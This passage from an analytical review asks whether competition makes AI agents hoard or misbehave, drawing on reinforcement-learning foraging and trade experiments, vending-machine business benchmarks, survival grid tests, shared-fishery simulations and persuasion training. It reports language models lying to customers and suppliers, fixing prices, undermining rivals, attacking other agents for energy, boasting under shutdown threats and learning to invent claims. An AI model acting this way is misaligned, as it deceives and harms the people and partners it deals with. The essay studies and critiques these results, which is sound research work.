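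With λ = 0.25, the more reliable of two training methods lowered the task reward from 104.9 to 94.4, which fits a switch to private pots. Partners' power over the two agents fell from 217 and 204 to 86 and 77. In a second version, a wrong ingredient caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points. The same method again lowered the task reward by about a tenth and almost eliminated the risk.

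Both agents in these experiments received the same task reward, so they had no conflict of interest. The extra term still made private equipment more attractive, as insurance against a partner's mistake or sabotage. In a world with granaries, it could encourage each teammate to keep its own store. It would not limit the size of that store, because it penalises only the power others have over the agent.

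### Exchange and tolerated theft

Agents can also learn to exchange food when each is rewarded only for its own results. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) placed four agents in a small world with fruit on one side and greens on the other. An agent earns 1 point per step when it eats both foods and 0.1 when it eats only one. The agents forage by day and lose points at night unless they stay near a campfire, so they spend long periods together with little to do.

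The agents could drop half a unit of food or pick up whatever lay on their square, but had no action for trading. They ate only what they had gathered until about round 55,000 of training, when they began to exchange food. In four of the five runs, they formed pairs in which each partner dropped some food, swapped places with the other, and picked up what the other had left.

Half a unit lasts five steps, so a completed exchange gains each partner between 4 and 4.5 points, depending on whether that partner would later run out of food. An agent that gives half a unit and gets nothing back loses only 0.5 points. Even so, the agents guarded their offers closely. When Garbus and Pollack made one partner try to cheat, the other always took its food back. But an outsider managed to intercept food from seven of the eight pairs.

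In the remaining run, one agent regularly dropped some greens for a second agent before going to trade with a third. When the researchers took control of the first agent and withheld the greens, the second agent interfered with the trade. Garbus and Pollack compare this to what biologists call tolerated theft, in which an animal lets others take food because defending it would be worse for the animal than losing it. The gift let the first agent trade undisturbed, so it is not evidence of concern for the second agent's hunger.

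Agents with more food than they could ever eat occasionally dropped the excess, because keeping it brought no benefit. When Garbus and Pollack removed the penalty for staying out at night, agents still dropped spare food but rarely gave anything in return. Giving away a useless surplus is therefore weak evidence that an agent would share something it could use.

Storing food could also replace exchange. Garbus and Pollack note that if patches were too rich, an agent could gather fruit one day and greens the next, and combine them with leftovers. It would then have less need of a partner. (These agents also earned a point for each new unit they gathered, so training directly rewarded gathering.)

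### Holding goods to trade

The prospect of trade gives agents a third reason to hold goods, besides uncertainty about their own future and the risk that rivals will take what they leave. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agents did not learn to trade when they could only drop items or give them away, since an agent had no reason to give before others had learned to give something back. They did learn when the game swapped goods automatically once both sides agreed. Garbus and Pollack's result suggests that long, repeated meetings can sometimes substitute for this built-in guarantee.

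Suppose an apple is worth 1 to a farmer that eats it now, but the farmer could trade it for a banana worth 5 if it meets a buyer in fifty steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the banana is worth about 3 now, so keeping the apple is better if the chance of a trade is above roughly a third. A partner who wants apples can therefore give the farmer a reason to save them, even without rivals or the risk of a bad harvest.

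A merchant has reason to hold goods it does not want to eat, as stock for trade rather than as a hoard. In the bartering experiments, prices came to reflect what was plentiful nearby, and some agents learned to buy goods where prices were low and carry them to where prices were high. If one apple buys two bananas on one side of the map and each banana buys two apples on the other, a merchant can turn one apple into four by carrying the two bananas across.

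### Does cooperative training prevent hoarding?

Shared rewards can stop teammates from racing one another to fill their granaries, but a team may still race outsiders. Suppose the two foragers from the earlier example now fully share their reward, and everyone who uses the field takes an equal share. With one outsider, the team gets 1 from a unit left standing and 0.9 from a stored one, so it should leave the grain. With two outsiders, the team gets only 0.75 from the standing unit, so it should store the grain, and the pair would strip the field even though each forager cooperates fully with its partner.

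OpenAI Five combined sharing within teams and rivalry between them, but it did not test this prediction because the heroes had no shared stock to conserve and could not freely choose whether to save gold. A direct test would train the same team with and without outsiders and compare how much it stores in each case.

Cooperative agents may also need to save in case of bad harvests. In the two-period saving problem, a lone forager that expected 5 or 15 units tomorrow saved 1.12. The table shows the best amount for each forager to save when all teammates face the same odds and fully share the reward.

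| Arrangement | Best saving per forager |
|---|---|
| Two teammates cannot pass food to each other | 1.12 |
| Two teammates pool their food, with independent harvests | 0.66 |
| Ten teammates pool their food, with independent harvests | 0.13 |
| Teammates pool their food, but all harvests fail together | 1.12 |

Pooling food works as insurance, because one forager's good harvest can make up for another's bad one. A shared reward does not provide this insurance if teammates cannot pass food to one another, and pooling does not protect against a drought that hits everyone. Cooperative training should therefore reduce precautionary saving in some worlds and leave it unchanged in others. A large store in a drought-prone world would not be evidence that cooperation had failed.

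A third difficulty is that agents may learn to cooperate only with familiar partners. The bartering paper explains that when agents have entirely common interests, each adapts to its partner's habits, which gives the partner little reason to try anything else. The pair can end up relying on quirks that no other agents share. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) adds that when interests only partly coincide, agents that cannot adapt to new partners miss chances to cooperate that would have benefited everyone.

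In one test, Garbus and Pollack kept agents' usual partners away from the campfire. Some of the remaining agents then traded with each other almost as much as possible, but many exchanged nothing. Although all of them had trained around the same fire, they had learned to trade with particular agents rather than with anyone who offered food.

The evidence is mixed. OpenAI reported in 2019 that OpenAI Five showed a "rudimentary ability" to play alongside human teammates, although it had trained only against other bots. But humans and bots on the same team had the same goal, so these games did not test whether the bots would share with someone whose interests differed from their own. An experimenter could test that by giving a cooperatively trained agent a surplus, placing it with a hungry stranger, and varying whether the stranger could ever repay the gift. If the agent gave only to its old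 teammates, it would have learned to help them rather than to share more generally.

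## Do language-model agents acquire more when they have rivals?

A language model has already learned most of what it will use to run a simulated business before a researcher gives it one. It has trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including plenty of advice on saving money and beating competitors, and its developers have trained it further as an assistant. Most studies of rivalry among language models put a finished model into a competitive setting without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These studies can show how competition affects a model's behavior during the test, but not what a model would learn from competing, because it learns nothing lasting during the test.

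These results are hard to compare with those for trained foragers, because even a language model that works alone has learned from text written by people who had competitors all their lives. It is not solitary in the way that an agent trained without rivals is. If a model stores more grain when it has a neighbour, it may be copying the way people write about neighbours and thieves. If it stores just as much when alone, rivals could still be the original cause, through their influence on the people who wrote its training text.

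### One vending machine or several

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays a daily fee. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, created the benchmark. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, each model starts with $500, handles 3,000 to 6,000 messages per run, and is scored only on its final bank balance.

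In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and transfer money. They know that the others are AI systems, but each has a human pseudonym that hides which model it is.

The business in the solo test has no competitors, but it still faces adversaries because some of its suppliers are dishonest and can take its money. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as the earlier Opus 4.7 did. In one run it spent over $9,000 on a "membership".

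The table gives final balances from 2026 and the earlier record set by Gemini 3 Pro. The first two entries come from a news article, *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, and the rest come from TechFeed.

| Setting | Model | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Alone | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Alone | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Arena, 24 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 |
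| Arena, 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 |
| Arena, 24 July | Kimi K3 | about $3,200 |

Some press reports confused the solo and competitive settings. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) present the $11,182 as the result of a competition. TechFeed reports it as the average of five solo runs, which matches Epoch AI's description of how Andon Labs calculates the solo score.

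Opus 5 therefore ended with about 37% less money in the Arena than it had made alone. The three competitors together made about $17,600, more than Opus 5 had made alone. As with the smaller catch per user in the fishing game, a smaller balance doesn't show that a model has become less acquisitive, because several sellers were dividing one location's customers.

The instructions tell each model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after one year. No balance is more than the task needs, so the balances aren't evidence of acquisitiveness in either setting. To test for acquisitiveness, an experimenter could ask for a balance of $2,000, which all these models can exceed, and record whether they keep squeezing suppliers and customers after reaching it. Comparing runs with and without competitors would show whether rivals make a difference.

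Unspent money is also not a reliable sign of hoarding. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. Andon Labs treats this as a failure typical of much weaker models and suspects a memory problem, though in a log of holdings it might look like a preference for keeping cash. Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning text at its highest reasoning setting as at the next one down, so it had to compress its record of past events more than twice as often. It did much better at the lower setting.

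### Lying alone and colluding in company

The models' behavior is more informative than their balances. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* links the model's solo record partly to lies. The model told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't, and it deceived suppliers about its purchase history. According to the same article, it also tried to coordinate prices with competitors, which must have happened in the Arena because a lone business has none.

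| Conduct | Possible without competitors? | A model that did it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to suppliers to get a better price | Yes | Opus 4.6, alone |
| Falsely claiming to have paid a refund | Yes | Opus 4.6, alone |
| Agreeing prices with other sellers | No | Opus 4.8 |
| Proposing a minimum price, then undercutting it | No | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Planning to make another seller dependent | No | Claude Fable 5 |

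A model can therefore deceive people for money without facing any competing seller. The Arena also gives it other agents to exploit, so a longer list of misconduct there doesn't prove that it has become more willing to misbehave. The fairest comparison would measure conduct possible in both settings, such as lies per negotiation with a supplier.

Agents in the Arena sometimes took resources from rivals or made their position worse. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers, and sold stock at a mark-up to competitors who badly needed it. The mark-up earned money directly, but sending competitors to expensive suppliers could help Opus only by weakening them, much like the hide-and-seek players that locked away boxes they had no use for.

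Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models, and found no case of the false refunds or supply pressure that those models had used. But in one run it agreed to a cartel, raised its main drink prices by about 34%, and later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". It also often threatened a price war against sellers who broke such agreements.

Claude Fable 5, the next model, was a partial step back. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer to dictate its prices. It reasoned that this would lock the other seller "into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It also invented a cheaper quote to pressure a supplier.

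Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs and was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Part of the gap arises because Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to reach an agreement. But the proportion of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice as high. Although Fable 5 was the most collusive model, it accumulated less than both of its competitors in the Arena.

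### What the Arena changes besides adding rivals

A price agreement raises all its members' profits at the customers' expense. Whether a member should keep to it depends on what that member is trying to maximise. Suppose two vending machines stand side by side. Each can costs its seller $1, and 100 customers a day buy from the cheaper machine, or split equally between the two if the prices match.

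| Prices | Seller A's daily profit | Seller B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.50 | $25 | $25 |
| Both charge $2.50 | $75 | $75 |
| A charges $2.40 and B charges $2.50 | $140 | $0 |

If A undercuts the agreed price of $2.50, and B returns to $1.50 for good the next day and A matches it, A earns an extra $65 once and then $50 less every day than under the agreement. An agent that wants the largest balance should therefore keep the agreement until the last day or two of the year, but one that only wants to finish ahead should break it, because it gains a $140 lead that B never makes up.

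GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct fits the second pattern. Vending Times reports that it suggested a minimum price and soon sold below that price. It finished ahead of Opus 5 on 24 July, though the balances alone can't show that undercutting was the reason.

The Arena's instructions can give models an incentive to rank highly. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card, quotes the prompt used for Claude Mythos Preview, which included a threat to shut down agents that made less money than the others. That version combined competitors, a relative payoff and a threat of shutdown, so if a model behaved worse there than it had alone, any of the three could be responsible.

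To help separate them, Andon Labs could give the lone business the same threat, tied to a fixed balance, or run the Arena with no threat and tell each agent to count only its own money. It could also run a yoked control in which a lone business loses customers on the schedule recorded in an Arena run.

Another difficulty in both settings is that the models often recognize that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 considered withholding a payment because the customers were simulated, and Opus 4.8 checked whether the simulation's rules banned price coordination before going ahead. Fable 5 still refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the models' limits may depend more on how easily others could detect the misconduct than on how much harm it would do.

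### Foraging alone, starving together

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed models on a 30-by-30 grid and described the rules without telling them to maximise anything or giving them any other goal. Moving costs 2 units of energy, staying still costs 1, and each food source adds 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. The design follows Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather sugar.

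In the first tests, which used single agents, GPT-4.1 reached nearly 3,000 units of energy over 200 steps. An agent that moved at every step would use 400 units, which eight food sources would supply. Reaching 3,000 requires about sixty. GPT-4.1 therefore gathered several times more than it could consume during the test, with no rival and no instruction to gather.

This is the clearest sign of solitary accumulation by a language model in these studies, but there are other possible explanations. An agent picks up food by stepping on it, so one that wandered across a rich grid would gather a surplus by accident. Comparing the agent's energy total with a random walker's would show how much of the surplus depended on choice. The agent also had no way to know that the test would end after 200 steps, so a large reserve could be prudent if it expected to live much longer.

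In a later experiment with many agents, those running GPT-4.1-mini mostly stayed where they were once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit of 60. GPT-4o agents kept exploring under the same conditions. Both models ran alongside other agents, so the presence of others alone doesn't explain the difference.

An agent's actions can also differ from what it writes about accumulation. Masumori and Ikegami print the reply of an agent with 343 units of energy and food on several nearby squares. It wrote that it was prioritising "systematic energy accumulation", then chose to stay still and passed up the food. It also had enough energy to reproduce or share, but did neither. An experimenter who graded only the text would have scored this agent as acquisitive.

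The most widely quoted result comes from a harsher test, in which two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Either agent could give the other energy, or kill it and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami then repeated the test, adding one sentence to tell the agents they were players in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared | Shared when told it was a game |
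|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model and prompt. GPT-4o's 83.3% would then mean five attacks in six trials, which is compatible with an underlying rate from about 36% to nearly 100%. No attacks in six trials is compatible with a rate of up to 46%. The drop from five attacks to one could also be due to chance. If the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time.

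Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models behave more aggressively, but their table doesn't support this well, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. They also infer from GPT-4o's calmer behaviour in the "game" that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often under both prompts. A model could also have learned from human writing that starving characters fight and that players in a game should be fair. All eight models are now at least a generation old.

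More importantly, these attacks are not acquisitive. An agent with 20 units of energy can last about twenty steps if it stays still, and taking another agent's 20 units would roughly double that. *Human Values Matter* would class such attacks as self-preservation. An experimenter could test for acquisitiveness by giving one agent 500 units and the other 20, then seeing whether the rich one attacked. Comparing the two agents' behaviour would separate the effect of need from the effect of merely having the chance to take more.

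### A lake shared by five

The fishing games and orchards test restraint better than the experiment with a starving pair, who have nothing to conserve. Researchers have given language models a problem similar to those games. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced GovSim, in which five models share a resource, such as a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the models decide how much to catch and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit.

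If each of the five catches 10 tons a month, the 50 tons left grow back to 100. If each tries to catch 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with only 40. That is less than the 60 they try to catch, so they empty the lake in the third month.

Most 2024 models failed tests of this kind. Only the most powerful ever kept a shared resource going, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs across the fishery, pasture and pollution scenarios. Piatti and colleagues put this down mainly to the models' failure to work out how their own catch would affect the group over time. Asking the models to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did made the resources last considerably longer. Communication between the models also helped.

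To test whether a model overfishes because it miscalculates, researchers can give it a private lake of 20 tons, from which it can safely catch 10 tons a month. A model that miscalculates would ruin this lake too, just as the lone foragers without memory exhausted their own supply in the experiment by Payne and colleagues. If the model preserves the private lake but helps to empty the shared one, the presence of others caused it to overfish.

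However, better reasoning does not guarantee restraint. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a game in which each decides how much to pay into a common fund. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated poorly, while some conventional models kept cooperation high. A model that can work out what the group needs may also work out that it can profit from the others' contributions. But keeping one's own money differs from taking too much from a shared lake, and neither study covers the models of 2026.

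### A debate with one survivor

In the Arena, agents faced competition and the threat of shutdown together. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows how much telling agents about such stakes can change their behaviour when the number of agents stays the same. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) debated a task over several rounds. In one of two versions, the researchers also told them that the debate was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be "removed from the platform".

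A language model then graded each contribution for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery, and Ma and colleagues combined these grades into a score for "over-competition". In a third version, a neutral judge commented on the quality of the proposals after each round.

| Task | Plain debate | One winner, loser removed | The same, with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding obscure facts | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
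| Answering open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Writing persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The threat had a much larger effect on tasks with no correct answer, where a model can try to win by praising its own work. It also lowered the quality of the work. On the essays, the score for factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26, then recovered to 0.36 with the judge. But on the fact-finding task, the judge reduced the share of correct answers from 20% to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that its comments discouraged the guesses that hard searches require.

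Agents flattered more when the judge was biased and praised some of them whatever they wrote. When the agents judged one another, hostility fell much as it did with the fair judge. The agents had rivals in all these versions, so their behaviour depended on how they expected others to assess them as well as on the competition itself.

Adding more competitors did not make the debates more hostile. The essays scored 0.92 with ten models, compared with 1.18 with four. This fits the earlier calculation that harming one rival helps less when there are many, but the group of ten also included several models that were less hostile to begin with.

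The plain debate also had several models, so the presence of others can't explain the difference. The instructions can, but they combine a single prize with the threat of removal. To separate the two, an experimenter could threaten a lone model with removal if its answer fell below a fixed standard and, in a separate test, offer a group one prize with no threat. If the lone model also began to boast, the threat alone would be enough to cause boasting. The debaters had nothing to gather or store, so the experiment tests how models compete for a prize, and any link to accumulating resources remains a guess.

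### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the weights of two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, by training them to write sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts. Each text had to be based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article, and the prompts told the model to stay faithful to it.

The procedure has four steps:

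1. The model writes two versions of a text from the same source.
2. Twenty simulated readers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, each choose the version they prefer.
3. Training makes the model more likely to produce the version that most readers chose, along with the reasoning that led to it.
4. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learns to predict what the readers thought of both versions.

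El and Zou then compared the trained model with the untrained one on 1,024 new sources. A result of 50% would mean that readers liked both equally. They used GPT-4o to check the sales pitches for misrepresentation, and the speeches and posts for figures that were not in the source. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Setting | Model | Readers choosing the trained model | False or invented claims before training | After training |
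|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's summary gives more striking figures: 14.0% more deceptive marketing for a 6.3% gain in sales, 22.3% more disinformation for a 4.9% gain in votes, and 188.6% more disinformation for a 7.5% gain in engagement. These are relative increases from low starting points. The 188.6% increase is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. In the sales and election pairs, the two numbers also come from different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain, for example, came from a Llama run without text feedback, in which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

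Popularity and false claims did not always rise together. When Qwen was trained without text feedback, its sales pitches gained only 0.08 percentage points in popularity, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their invented figures became rarer. Still, success and misconduct both increased in most runs, so training for approval can teach a model to mislead.

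### Rivalry or approval?

El and Zou's training pits two drafts by the same model against each other, although they describe their result as the effect of market competition. The sales and social media prompts mention no opponent, and the election prompt only implies one by referring to voters' choice. The model doesn't see a competitor's text before it writes, and no competitor adapts to it. Training makes one pass over the preferred texts, without the repeated cycle that drives self-play.

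Suppose 12 of the 20 readers prefer draft A to draft B, so training keeps A. If the readers had instead seen one draft at a time and marked it out of ten, A would probably have had the higher average, and training would still have kept it. In both cases the model learns to write what readers like, because the contest is another way of measuring their approval.

El and Zou did not run this non-competitive control. They compared trained models with untrained ones, and the two training methods with each other. They did repeat the experiment with different readers, which provides some indirect evidence. The new readers were described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, with no life story. The contest was otherwise the same.

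| Average change after training | Readers with life stories | Readers with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist language in speeches | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Invented figures in speeches | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Invented figures in posts | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | +22.1% | −5.7% |

The trained models beat the untrained ones by at least as much on average with the second set of readers as with the first, but some kinds of misconduct no longer increased. If competition itself taught the models to mislead, changing the readers should have mattered less. The pattern fits the simpler explanation that each model learned whatever its own readers rewarded. El and Zou suggest that readers with outside knowledge might penalise invented claims.

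Rivals could still matter outside the experiment. A company with no competitors might be content with an honest pitch that sells well enough, while one that is losing customers may keep training its model for a few more sales. Competition would then influence how hard people decide to train the model, but the model would not need a rival of its own to learn the resulting behavior.

The experiment also has no resource that a model can keep. A sale or vote won by one text is lost to the other, which resembles taking from an open pool, but the model can't store votes or decide that it has enough. To test acquisitiveness more directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on the lone vending business and another in the Arena, with the same instructions and amount of practice. Each copy would then run a business alone with a modest sales target and no threat of shutdown. If the Arena copy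 kept accumulating long after meeting the target and the other copy stopped, the difference would be due to training with rivals.
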